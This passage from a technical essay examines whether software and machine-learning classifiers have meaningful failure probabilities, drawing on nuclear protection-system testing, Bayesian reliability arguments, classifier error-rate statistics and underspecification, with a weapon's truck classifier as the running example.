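- They work out how each event would change the temperature, pressure, coolant flow and neutron flux over time, and feed those changing readings to the system.
- They reset the software after each demand, so that every test starts from the same state.
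- They check that the system ordered a shutdown, which is the right response to every simulated event.

The reset supports the assumption that the tests are independent, which is harder to defend in other settings. It also lets testers skip the waiting time between demands. Real demands on a reactor protection system may come a year apart, so 5,000 of them could take 5,000 years. At five minutes each, 5,000 simulated demands take about 17 days of running time.

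The final version of the primary system went through 5,000 simulated demands. According to Bishop and Povyakalo, this supported the claim of one in a thousand at 99 per cent confidence, the level that the British regulator recommends. By the formula, 5,000 demands without a failure support a slightly stronger claim, about 0.92 in a thousand. Littlewood and Strigini describe the target as modest and the demonstration as successful, and use it as their main example of a safety-critical program whose failure probability engineers have bounded by test. However, the testers at Sizewell B had the hardware for only one component of the protection system.

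It matters that this was the final version. If a test in such a campaign shows a failure, engineers correct the software and restart the count from zero. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) likewise expects testing of a newer reactor design to use the software as it stands at the end of production. Restarting is necessary but does not remove all the risk. An unacceptable version has up to a 1 per cent chance of passing by luck, so if a developer submits ten such versions in turn, the chance that one of them passes is up to about 10 per cent. An assessor should ask how many versions failed before the one that passed.

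American researchers ran a similar exercise on the control system of a test loop at a research reactor in Idaho. They took accident scenarios from the plant's risk assessment and used an automated platform, described in the NRC's report on the work, to feed the signals to the system and check for a shutdown command. The NRC's *Minutes of the ACRS DI&C Subcommittee Meeting* (2015) record a presenter's statement that 10,000 runs produced no failures to shut down. The minutes also record that the system once gave no shutdown signal when it should have, and that about 100 repeats of the same case did not reproduce the failure. Either the input included something the team had not recorded, such as the exact timing, or the fault lay outside the program. Counting that run as a failure raises the 99 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure probability from 4.6 in 10,000 to about 6.6 in 10,000.

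Statistical tests can also find faults. Researchers at Bristol University tried them on a turret-control program that had already been through standard industry tests. They found all the faults that the earlier tests had found, and some more, according to their case study for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research. EDF Energy (2024), which runs Britain's nuclear power stations, lists statistical tests among the ways to compensate for gaps an assessment finds in how a manufacturer developed an off-the-shelf device.

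### The limit at one in a billion

For some catastrophic failures on civil airliners, the target is no more than one in a billion hours, or 10^-9 per hour. Such a strict target is easier to justify when a whole fleet is considered. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and the system is probably one of many on each aircraft. The 10 per cent figure implies that each aircraft flies about nine hours a day.

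Showing this rate by testing, at 99 per cent confidence, would take 4.6 billion failure-free hours. One test rig would need about 525,000 years, and a thousand rigs would need 525. A flight-control system also runs continuously, so testers cannot save time by skipping the gaps between demands, as they can with a reactor. Littlewood and Strigini reach the same order of magnitude with a Bayesian argument. They show that an assessor with no earlier opinion, who has watched a program run for some period without failing, should give even odds that it will last as long again. Ricky Butler and George Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reaches the same conclusion, and Ladkin and Littlewood treat the two papers as the classic works on the subject.

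Fixing faults does not close the gap either. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system whose developers corrected each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later corrections remove rarer ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A better statistical model would not help, because any feasible test produces too little evidence.

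Software may still be that reliable. Littlewood and colleagues point to software that had run for many years in hundreds of aircraft without failing. But that confidence came after the aircraft had flown, and a regulator has to decide before they do. Littlewood and Strigini advise designing the wider system so that it doesn't depend on such a figure for the software. British nuclear guidance of the time did this by never allowing an assumed failure probability lower than one in 10,000 for safety-critical software, with other safeguards making up the difference.

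Littlewood and Strigini also observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the sophisticated technology that protects against the enemy conflicts with the simple, conservative design that protects against the system's own faults. An image classifier is even further from the limit of what testing can measure. If it makes a mistake on one demand in a few hundred, testing it on several thousand will measure that rate quite well, provided that they are representative of the demands it will meet in use.

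### Misuse, validity and evidence

The 2022 letter uses this limit to separate what is right in Daniels and Tudor's paper from what is wrong. Littlewood and Strigini write that the paper mixes objections to the misuse of models, their validity and the adequacy of evidence. Separating these objections is useful because they have different remedies.

The calendar program that fails on 29 February is a case of misuse, since its testers could have sampled other dates. Littlewood and Strigini say that common misuse would be a real concern, but that Daniels and Tudor cite no instances of it. Ladkin and Littlewood give some reason to think it happens. Assessors had told Ladkin that a sizeable number of developers wanted to "put in the numbers" from their operating records and read off a safety integrity level. In one of Ladkin and Littlewood's scenarios, a client has about 100 million failure-free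 hours on a real-time operating system. Their table requires about half that, 46 million hours, to show at 99 per cent confidence that the system meets the least strict rate in level 3, below one failure in ten million hours. The client's hours still prove little, because no two runs are likely to be alike and the client cannot show that future use will repeat the same distribution.

Validity is about whether a Bernoulli process describes the system at all. The counter program raises this question because its chance of failing changes from one run to the next. Littlewood and Strigini accept that the model does not always fit, and point to a large literature on more general models, some of which drop the assumption of a constant failure probability. They also mention a simpler remedy for stored state, which is to count it as part of the input.

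Nobody can run enough tests to show that a system meets the billion-hour target, even though the statistical model may be perfectly suitable. Littlewood and Strigini agree with Daniels and Tudor on this, and argued it themselves in 1993. But they object to Daniels and Tudor also rejecting statistical methods for systems with modest targets. They cite Sizewell B as a counterexample, and think that rejecting these methods would encourage builders to claim that a system is safe because they followed accepted practice.

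Littlewood and Strigini also say that the good record of airliners would become a proper argument only with evidence that most certified systems really had reached one failure in a billion hours, and that following DO-178C was the reason. With both, one could estimate the probability that the next aircraft would reach the target too. They expect that this estimate would still leave too high a chance of a catastrophe during the aircraft type's lifetime, though tests and flying hours could then reduce it. The demand in the letter is fair, but it applies to their own side as well, since Ladkin and Littlewood knew of very few cases in which anyone had shown an assessor that software met its reliability target.

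### A profile that testers can state and sample

The input-stream argument gives a failure probability only if testers can write down the operational profile and draw demands from it. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the future distribution of inputs must be identical to the one in the test record, and that "very similar" is not enough. Their example is a program with a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the supplier's records leave that combination out because maintenance is not normal use. If the combination occasionally occurs in the buyer's application, the program will fail each time, even though the new inputs otherwise match the old ones.

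Bishop and Povyakalo's 2016 paper shows how much a known mismatch between test and use weakens a claim about failure probability. Suppose a better classifier than the one in the table handles 4,600 demands in the quiet area's mix without a mistake. Its makers can claim, with 99 per cent confidence, that its failure probability there is below 0.1 per cent. Only 46 of those demands were in smoke, too few to rule out a failure probability of about 10 per cent in smoke. In the other area, where smoke makes up a fifth of the demands, the same record supports only a limit of 20 per cent of 10 per cent, or 2 per cent, which is 20 times weaker. The true failure probability may be much lower, but the test doesn't show that it is.

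Testers can prepare for this by adding tests where the profile is uncertain. If the component handled 4,140 clear scenes, 1,380 partly hidden vehicles and 920 smoke scenes without failure, the claim of 0.1 per cent would hold for both areas. That is 6,440 demands, 40 per cent more than before. If the mix is completely unknown, testers need the full 4,600 in each kind of scene, 13,800 in all. These figures still assume that the demands within each kind are a fair sample of those in the field.

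The reactor's engineers have a list of plant events, and the right response to each is a shutdown. The classifier's makers have no such automatic check, so somebody has to decide what each picture really shows. If the labelers are wrong once in 200, their mistakes are about as frequent as the classifier's in the quiet area, and the testers can't tell the two apart by counting disagreements. Littlewood and colleagues defended failure probabilities for ordinary programs, but in the same 1998 report they advised against neural networks in high-integrity systems because people could not readily validate their output.

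Even the list of demands may be wrong. Littlewood and colleagues count this as a third source of uncertainty, since designers often decide that some combinations of inputs cannot occur. They cite the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused software from Ariane 4 and failed when its launch produced conditions that the software's designers had not planned for. If the truck classifier passed all 13,800 demands, its testers would have a sound claim for any mix of clear, partly hidden and smoky scenes. But those tests would put no limit on its failure probability in a desert where blowing sand covers the vehicles.

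## The case that the probability measures ignorance

The input-stream argument treats the failure probability per demand as a fixed number, but testing never reveals that number exactly. After 4,603 demands without a failure, a buyer can say that an unacceptable component would almost certainly have failed by now. Buyers usually want to know instead how likely it is that this component is unacceptable. On the third view, a probability answers that question by stating how strongly an assessor should believe a claim, given the evidence.

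### Two kinds of uncertainty

The failure region of a frozen classifier has a fixed size, measured as the share of demands that fall inside it. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) separates two kinds of uncertainty that an assessor has. Uncertainty about which demand comes next is aleatory, meaning it is in the world, while uncertainty about the size of the failure region is epistemic, meaning it is in someone's beliefs about the world. Tossing a coin many times can show whether it is fair, but it doesn't help anyone predict the next toss. Testing a classifier likewise reduces only the epistemic uncertainty.

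Suppose two assessors examine the same truck classifier. The first is sure that it fails on 1 per cent of demands. The second thinks failure rates of 0.1 per cent and 1.9 per cent are equally likely. Both give a 1 per cent chance of failure on the next demand, but for the next 100 demands, the first gives a 37 per cent chance of no failures and the second gives 53 per cent. The probability of failure on the next demand therefore does not show how much of the uncertainty further tests could remove.

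### When the order of results doesn't matter

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, held that a probability is always somebody's degree of belief. That seems to leave no room for an unknown failure rate, but in the 1930s he showed how to recover one. Suppose a tester writes down the results of a series of demands as a string of successes and failures. The tester judges the results exchangeable if their order carries no information, so that any two strings of the same length with the same number of failures are equally probable. De Finetti proved that a person who would make this judgement about a series of any length must reason as if there were one unknown rate p, with independent trials at that rate. In symbols, the probability of a particular string with k failures in n demands is

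∫ p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) dF(p)

where F describes how the person's belief is spread over the possible values of p.

The tester only has to claim that the order of the test results is irrelevant, not that the classifier behaves randomly or has a failure rate hidden inside it. This answers part of Daniels and Tudor's complaint, because a constant failure probability no longer has to be a fact about the software.

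Exchangeable results need not be independent. The undecided assessor at first puts the chance of failure on the next demand at 1 per cent, and raises it to 1.8 per cent after seeing one failure. The failure leads the assessor to give more weight to the higher rate, without making the next demand any harder.

The judgement can also be wrong. If a Patriot battery tracked 40 test targets and then lost ten, a sensible tester would take into account that the ten losses came last, after the longest running time. Successive frames of one netted truck raise the same problem. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives Bayesian methods for such cases, but these need more than one unknown rate.

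### A thousand clean demands

To calculate a belief, an assessor needs a starting point, called a prior, which spreads belief over the possible failure probabilities before the test. The test results then shift belief towards the values that made those results likely. A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After n clean demands, the belief that the failure probability is at most b is then

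1 − (1 − b)^(n+1)

With a uniform prior, 1,000 clean demands give a probability of 1 − 0.997^1001, or about 95 per cent, that the failure probability is below 0.3 per cent. The chance of failure on the next demand is one in 1,002. The failure-free test formula also gives about 95 per cent for the same limit, which explains why people often confuse the two methods. Bishop and colleagues say that 4,602 clean demands give 99 per cent confidence in a failure probability below one in a thousand. That is one fewer than the formula requires, and the uniform prior accounts for the difference.

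A uniform prior gives even odds that the classifier fails on more than half of its demands, so it is less neutral than it may sound. A few dozen clean results remove most of that belief, which makes the tests seem very informative. Another assessor might know that, of the supplier's last hundred classifiers, 99 failed on 0.5 per cent of demands and one on 0.1 per cent. This assessor starts with a 1 per cent belief that the new classifier's failure rate is below the limit of 0.3 per cent, which is more than the 0.3 per cent belief under the uniform prior. After the same 1,000 clean demands, the assessor's belief is only 36 per cent, because a classifier that fails on 0.5 per cent of demands still has some chance of passing.

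### The least confidence the evidence allows

If the answer depends on the prior, a buyer can reasonably ask whose prior it should be. Experts rarely have a complete prior. Bishop and colleagues note that it is hard to get experts to state even one or two points of it, such as "I am 99 per cent sure that the failure probability is below 0.0005". They use conservative Bayesian inference, which considers every prior consistent with the expert's statements and reports the least favourable result.

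The licensing of Sizewell B prompted the question. The original requirement for the reactor's primary protection system was a failure probability no worse than one in 10,000, but the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported it. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough. Bishop and colleagues recall people reasoning that if they were fairly confident of one in 10,000, they could claim one in 1,000 and treat that claim as true. Nobody had worked out whether this reasoning was legitimate.

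Take the expert who is 99 per cent sure of a failure probability below 0.0005. In the worst case consistent with that statement, the failure probability is exactly 0.0005 if the expert is right, and the system fails every time if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0105

or about one in 95. The 1 per cent of doubt accounts for nearly all of it. By the same sum, the shortcut at Sizewell works only if the experts are 99.91 per cent sure of the stricter figure.

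Evidence of clean operation changes this quickly. One clean demand rules out a system that always fails, and after 50 the most damaging possibility left is a system that fails about 2 per cent of the time. The worst-case chance of failure on the next demand drops to 0.000573, or about one in 1,750. It will never fall below 0.0005, however long the testing lasts, because the expert said nothing about how belief is spread below that value.

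Salako and Zhao review a version that suits a buyer with a fixed limit. The assessor states a belief θ that the failure probability is no higher than a strict goal ε, and the buyer wants to know how confident to be in a looser limit b. The worst prior puts θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above the limit, since an unacceptable component has the best chance of passing if it is only slightly unacceptable. After n clean demands the least confidence is

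θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

For the truck classifier, with a goal of 0.1 per cent and a limit of 0.3 per cent, this gives:

| Belief before testing that the goal is met | Least belief in the limit after 1,000 clean demands | After 3,000 clean demands |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 45% | 98% |
| 1% | 7% | 80% |

The uniform prior assigns a probability of only 0.1 per cent to meeting the goal. An assessor who could justify only that probability would have less than 1 per cent confidence in the limit after 1,000 clean demands, rather than 95 per cent. Almost all of the 95 per cent came from the shape of the prior, which nobody had defended.

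The first methods of this kind assumed a test without failures, which suits a reactor but rarely a classifier. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends them to self-driving cars that sometimes fail during testing. Their application to classifiers is at an early stage, and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes the work on classifiers with two labels as preliminary. The same paper cites methods that count a failure-free record from before a software change as evidence about the new version, if the assessor can justify some belief that the new version is an improvement. This would help a team that has retrained its classifier, but the team would need evidence for that belief, because retraining can fix the error on the netted truck and introduce one on the coach.

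### Software that may be perfect

One might instead believe the component has no failure region. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call a program "possibly perfect" if it may never suffer a critical failure however long it runs. They consider a safety system with two channels, either of which can shut a plant down. One channel is complex, like the primary system at Sizewell B with its 100,000 or so lines of code, and everybody assumes it contains faults. The other is simple enough that its makers may have got it completely right.

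The probability that the simple channel is imperfect is useful because an assessor can multiply it by the complex channel's failure probability. If the simple channel is perfect, the system works on every demand. If it is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails whenever the complex channel does. If the complex channel's failure probability is one in 1,000 and the simple channel has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect, the product is one in 100,000. They add another one in 100,000 for causes common to both channels, such as a mistake in the safety requirements, which gives two in 100,000. Perfection doesn't vary from demand to demand, so this calculation avoids the usual objection to multiplying two channels' failure probabilities, which is that both may fail on the same hard demands.

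An assessor who is 90 per cent sure that a program is perfect can also be at least 90 per cent sure that it will never fail, whether it meets a hundred demands or a million. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, lists such predictions about a system's whole life among the uses of a belief in perfection.

Testing alone gives weak support for such a belief. Suppose an assessor gives even odds that a program is perfect, and otherwise expects it to fail once in 2,000 demands. After 5,000 demands without failure, belief in perfection rises from 50 to 92 per cent. If the alternative is a fault that causes one failure in a million demands, the same test raises it to only 50.1 per cent. Bishop and colleagues show that enough failure-free demands bring belief in perfection close to certainty, but their calculation leaves out faults this rare.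 Littlewood and Rushby look for stronger evidence, mainly a formal specification that captures the critical requirements and a proof that the program meets it. A single failure in the final tests refutes the claim of perfection, and the makers must replace the whole channel.

An image classifier can't meet these conditions. It has no formal specification of a truck, it isn't simple, and it has usually made mistakes in testing. Even if it had made none, there would be little reason to believe it was perfect, since tiny changes to a picture can alter the label. An assessor should assume a failure probability above zero from the start. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes doing this for self-driving cars, where mechanical failures alone put a lower limit on that probability.

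The case is better for a very small learned controller, such as one that sets a valve from two sensor readings. Its makers can write down the right response to every pair of readings and may be able to prove that the network gives it. A weapon's designers could also put a simple interlock around an image classifier to block any release outside a marked area, and the interlock might count as possibly perfect. Multiplying the classifier's probability of failure by the interlock's probability of being imperfect would then be valid for strikes outside the area. It would not be valid for a strike on a bus inside the area that the classifier mistakes for a truck, because the interlock would not block that strike.

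### Brookhaven and the US nuclear regulator

The NRC had to decide whether its risk assessments could include software failures, and it gave the work to Brookhaven National Laboratory. In *A Review of Software-Induced Failure Experience*, Chu, Martinez-Guridi and colleagues (2006) found failure described in the literature either as a property of the software alone or as meaningful only within the system the software serves. They warned that if a program's function is defined narrowly enough, the program never fails, because it always does what the definition says. A classifier that calls a truck a bus has still done its arithmetic correctly. In the model that Chu and colleagues propose, a state of the plant triggers a dormant fault in the software.

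In 2008 the NRC asked Brookhaven to convene specialists from around the world to agree on a "philosophical basis" for including software failures. It released the workshop's report in November 2009, according to the NRC's *Transmittal of Report on Workshop on Philosophical Basis for Incorporating Software Failures* (2009). The result appears in the NRC's *Development of Quantitative Software Reliability Models for Digital Protection Systems* (2013). The panel held that "software failure is basically a deterministic process", and that people use probabilities because they don't know all the variables that define it. The experts also agreed on four points:

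- Software fails.
- People can treat the occurrence of its failures probabilistically.
- Software failure rates and probabilities are meaningful.
- Reliability models of digital systems can include them.

The panel attributes everything to incomplete knowledge, which blurs the two uncertainties. An operator who knew every fault in a reactor's software would still not know when the next pipe will burst. The agreement also left open how to estimate the failure probabilities. Brookhaven planned to ask experts how well the developers had carried out each stage of their work, convert the answers into a number of remaining defects and then into a failure probability, and use that as the prior for statistical tests. It would also update a neutral prior with the same tests, for comparison. The NRC's advisory subcommittee was sceptical about basing a prior on expert opinion, because the experts might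 be biased and a density of faults is difficult to convert into a failure rate. Tests without failures can correct a poor prior only if there are enough of them.

### Whose property is a belief?

An engineer may object that a belief belongs to the assessor, not the weapon. A munition doesn't become more reliable because a committee grows more confident in it. If the committee learns that its test pictures included no trucks under nets, its confidence should fall, even though the munition hasn't changed.

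The reply is that the statement contains two numbers. As Ladkin put it on the safety engineers' mailing list, a statistical claim about software gives a degree of confidence in a likelihood of failure. In "95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.3 per cent", the 0.3 per cent is about the munition in a stated use, and the 95 per cent is about the evidence. De Finetti would not have accepted that a real failure rate lies behind the belief. Bishop and colleagues do accept one, because unlimited representative tests, with a perfect judge of each result, would measure it to any accuracy. On either view, the assessor should revise the belief in the same way when test results come in.

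The objection still holds against a supplier who merges the two numbers into one, as the two assessors did when they both said 1 per cent. It also holds against a contract that pays for a stated level of belief, because the supplier could earn the money by persuading the assessor to adopt a more generous prior. In the table for the truck classifier, raising the opening belief from 10 to 80 per cent raises the final figure from 45 to 97 per cent after 1,000 clean demands, but only from 98 to 99.9 per cent after 3,000. A buyer who distrusts the opening belief can therefore ask for the extra 2,000 demands.

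## The case that a learned component's error rate is an ordinary statistic

Machine-learning engineers seldom ask whether a classifier can have a failure rate. They expect any useful classifier to make mistakes, so they count its mistakes on pictures that were not used to train it and decide whether there are too many. They define the error rate using a loss, which is a score for each answer. In the simplest case, the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and the error rate is the average loss over the distribution that the pictures come from.

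With that loss, the average is the total probability of the pictures that the classifier gets wrong. This is the same sum as the failure probability per demand, with the data distribution in place of the operational profile. The machine-learning view and the input-stream argument therefore use the same mathematics and differ only in the habits of the engineers. Reactor engineers start from a list of plant events and hope for a test without failures, while machine-learning engineers start from the labelled pictures they could collect and expect some failures.

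### Fifty mistakes in 5,000 pictures

Suppose the supplier of the truck classifier photographs vehicles on road A and sets aside 5,000 of the pictures before training begins. The finished classifier mislabels 50 of them, so the supplier reports an error rate of 1 per cent. Zhao and colleagues call this a maximum-likelihood estimate, because 50 mistakes in 5,000 are more likely at a failure probability of 1 per cent than at any other.

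Another 5,000 pictures from the same road would probably give a slightly different count. If the pictures are independent draws, the number of mistakes follows the binomial distribution, and the standard error of the estimate is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 5,000), or 0.14 percentage points. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.74 to 1.32 per cent. If the true rate were 1.32 per cent, the supplier would have a 1-in-40 chance of counting 50 mistakes or fewer, and if it were 0.74 per cent, the same chance of counting 50 or more.

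| Test pictures | Mistakes | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 1% | 0.33% to 2.32% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 1% | 0.74% to 1.32% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 1% | 0.91% to 1.09% |

The pictures have to be new to the classifier because a network can memorise much of its training set. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a network mislabelled 2.0 per cent of the photographs it had trained on and 8.5 per cent of new ones.

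Held-out pictures also lose their value as a test if a team keeps reusing them. Suppose a team trains 20 models that all have a true error rate of 1 per cent and make unrelated mistakes. If it tests them all on the same 5,000 pictures and keeps the best, that model will typically have a measured error rate of about 0.74 per cent. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety functions, suggests keeping test data independent of training data, if necessary by giving the tests to a separate team. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

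The report also warns that a single figure can obscure safety problems. Zhao and colleagues give the example of traffic lights, where reading red as green is dangerous but reading green as red is mostly a nuisance. For a truck classifier inside a weapon, the dangerous mistake is to call a bus a truck. If five of the supplier's 50 mistakes are of that kind, their estimated rate is 0.1 per cent, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.23 per cent. The test measures this rate much less precisely than the overall error rate, since the upper end of the interval is about seven times the lower, compared with less than twice for all mistakes together.

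All these intervals assume that the test pictures are a fair sample of those the classifier will receive in use, which they often aren't. Zhao and colleagues note that developers normally collect similar numbers of pictures in every category, because they want the model to do well on all of them and may not know how people will use it. TR 5469 suggests including rare but dangerous events in proportion to their risk, not their frequency. If the supplier therefore makes 1,000 of the 5,000 test pictures netted trucks, a classifier that always misreads them will have a test error rate of at least 20 per cent. On road A, where nets cover 0.8 per cent of the vehicles, those mistakes add only 0.8 percentage points to the error rate. The supplier can correct for this by weighting each kind of picture by how common it is on the road, but only if somebody knows how common it is.

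### Why nobody fixes one mistake at a time

A programmer who finds a failure in hand-written code can usually trace it to a line, and the line to a requirement. In machine learning, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the choice of training data and loss takes the place of the specification. The text states, "What is not in the data cannot be learned." A component may misread a truck only because its training pictures had too few nets in them.

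They also explain that training pictures added to reduce one risk change how the network handles the others, so nobody can test the effect of one group of pictures on its own. In ordinary safety software, by contrast, designers try to keep safeguards from interfering with each other so that they can check each one separately.

Suppose the supplier adds pictures of netted trucks to the training set, and mistakes on the 5,000 test pictures fall from 50 to 45. The new model corrects 20 old mistakes and makes 15 new ones. If retraining had no real effect on the error rate, each of these 35 changes would be equally likely to be a correction or a new mistake, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 15 would occur about half the time. So the supplier can't claim an overall improvement, and some of the 15 new mistakes may be worse than the 20 the model corrected.

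An image classifier also has no fixed number of faults to repair. Tiny changes to a picture can alter the label the classifier gives it, so the pictures it gets wrong probably form a great many small regions scattered among those it gets right. "Three known faults" is a useful description of a hand-written program, but a list of the pictures a classifier gets wrong would have no natural end, so an error rate is more informative than any list.

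### Testing the neighbourhood of each picture

An accuracy test samples single points. Zhao and colleagues also want to know what the classifier does around those points. The team came from the University of Liverpool, Heriot-Watt University and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a research agency of the UK Ministry of Defence, which paid for part of the work. Their measure, the probability of misclassification per input, is

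λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input lands in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the classifier gets wrong. The method has five steps:

- The assessors measure the smallest distance between two examples with different labels, and make the cells slightly narrower than that. Each cell should then have only one right answer.
- They estimate how often inputs land in each cell by placing a small hump of probability on every recorded input and adding up the humps. This needs no labels, so old recordings or simulations will do.
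- They take the right answer for a cell from the labelled examples in it. If there are none, they let the classifier vote, by running it on random inputs from the cell and adopting the commonest label. If the examples disagree, they count the whole cell as wrong.
- They draw random inputs from each cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong.
- They put the estimates into the formula and calculate an upper confidence limit from the uncertainty in each one.

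The comparison with the right answer matters because a classifier can be perfectly stable and still useless. For example, if it labels everything a dog, no small change to the input alters its output.

Because the method keeps the two factors apart, an assessor who moves the classifier from road A to road B needs only a new estimate of where the inputs land. Zhao and colleagues tried it on three sets of points in a square and on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs):

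| Data | Error on test set | Cells assessed | Average error per cell, unweighted | Probability of misclassification per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points, worked example | 1.80% | 62,500 | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse data | 8.00% | 62,500 | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense data | 0.79% | 250,000 | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 170,000 | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR10 | 8.53% | 23,000 | 23.81% | 23.44% |

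In the worked example, weighting inputs by how often they occur in use raises the estimated error rate from 0.30 to 0.49 per cent, because the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where most of the inputs also fall. The paper reports an estimate of 0.4891 per cent and an upper limit of 0.4899 per cent at 97.5 per cent confidence. Its formula gives that limit only if the column labelled as a variance actually contains standard deviations. If the column contains variances, the limit is about 0.88 per cent.

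The gap between the test error and the final estimate is harder to explain. If the data represent the operational profile, as the method assumes, both figures estimate the same quantity, yet one is nearly four times the other. Chance in the test set may account for some of this, and so may the vote in empty cells. If the classifier gets an entire empty cell wrong, its wrong label wins the vote, and the method records no error there. Zhao and colleagues accept that the vote is a strong assumption where a model does worse than guessing, and suggest focusing human labelling on such areas. The narrow confidence limit does not cover this risk, since it reflects only sampling error within the method.

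### From a square to a photograph

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. With 250 divisions along each side, a square has 62,500 cells and a cube has 15.6 million. An MNIST digit has 784 pixel values and a CIFAR10 photograph has 3,072, so nobody could visit every cell in either input space.

Zhao and colleagues dealt with this by training another network to summarise each picture in a few numbers, 8 for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR10. They divided this smaller space into cells, ranked the cells by how often inputs land in them, and assessed only the most frequent. Each CIFAR10 cell took 6.74 seconds, so assessing 23,000 cells one after another would take about 43 hours. They left out the variance for both image datasets, so those two estimates have no confidence limit.

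Untested cells limit how low the claimed error rate can be. If the tested cells receive 99 per cent of all inputs and the assessor cautiously counts the rest as failures, the total cannot be below 1 per cent, which is already the supplier's whole error rate. Applying the average from the tested cells to the untested ones gives a lower figure, but it assumes that rare inputs are no harder than common ones. The truck under a net is a counterexample, because it is rare on road A and the classifier gets it wrong.

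For the two image collections, the final estimate is higher than the test error, and for CIFAR10 almost three times as high, because the networks do worse on slightly altered pictures than on the originals. A camera in service might not encounter so many bad alterations. The method treats every small alteration within a cell as equally likely, while real changes, such as those in lighting, follow patterns. The 23 per cent figure is therefore probably more useful as a warning about fragility than as a forecast of errors in service. Zhao and colleagues call their solutions preliminary, though they doubt that anybody has an equally rigorous method with weaker assumptions.

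### The training recipe and the model it produces

The randomness in training comes from a seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. If the supplier retrains with a different seed, the result is a different model, which may have almost the same error rate but make different mistakes.

Suppose the supplier trains five models that differ only in their random seed and tests each on the same 5,000 pictures from road A, 40 of which show netted trucks. The last column gives each model's error rate on a road where 12 per cent of the vehicles are netted and the rest of the traffic has the same mix as on road A.

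| Model | Mistakes in 5,000 | Mistakes on the 40 netted trucks | Error rate on road A | Error rate with more nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 38 | 1.00% | 11.6% |
| B | 47 | 3 | 0.94% | 1.7% |
| C | 52 | 20 | 1.04% | 6.6% |
| D | 49 | 35 | 0.98% | 10.7% |
| E | 52 | 9 | 1.04% | 3.5% |

The test on road A does not distinguish these models, yet on the second road model A fails about seven times as often as model B. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, because the training data and the test score do not determine which of many different models the training process will produce. The term spread after 2020, when a large group of researchers, most of them at Google, described the problem in image recognition, medicine and language processing.

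The training procedure has one failure probability and the model that the supplier delivers has another. Before the supplier picks a seed, the chance that the resulting model will misread a given netted truck might be about one in two, and this chance is real because the seed has not been picked yet. The delivered model's failure region is already fixed, so a buyer who receives model A doesn't benefit if models B and E would have done better.

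Suppliers can easily report the first probability as if it were the second. For the five models, the average error rate on road A is 1.00 per cent, and the standard deviation between seeds is only 0.04 percentage points, compared with a standard error of 0.14 points for a single model. The smaller figure leaves out the uncertainty about which pictures the supplier happened to collect, because all five models were tested on the same ones, so it makes the error rate look more precisely known than it is.

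Cross-validation raises the same problem. Engineers divide the data into, say, five parts, train a model on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat until each part has been used for testing. TR 5469 points out that the score can change with each division of the data. The average of the five scores describes the training procedure. Engineers often train a sixth model on all the data and deliver that one, which has no held-out score of its own.

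The procedure's figure is still the right one when the buyer doesn't yet know which model will arrive, as when a contract provides for retraining before each delivery. The spread between seeds on difficult pictures is then a fair guide to what could go wrong. Once the model exists, the buyer should ask for a fresh test of that model, with enough pictures of netted trucks to tell A from B.

### Systematic, random or a third kind

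Under IEC 61508 the misread truck is a systematic failure, and TR 5469 keeps that definition. But TR 5469 also finds that AI does not fit existing practice well, and it sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can apply the existing safety standards to Class I, and they need extra methods as well for Class II. Nobody knew of adequate methods for Class III when TR 5469 came out. One neural network can fall into several classes, with its supporting code libraries in Class I and the trained model more likely in Class II or III.

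TR 5469 also notes that AI models are often deterministic although their outputs seem probabilistic, and that complex, incompletely defined surroundings create "a new type of uncertainty" beyond current safety assessments. It therefore borrows from the treatment of random hardware failures. Assessors may treat the model as if its behaviour were probabilistic and set a confidence limit on its error for a given input distribution, though this gives no hard upper bound. For a function that detects people, TR 5469 derives the size of the test set from a target failure rate and a confidence level. In effect, it defines the misread truck as a systematic failure but measures it like a random one, a use of statistics it calls relatively novel.

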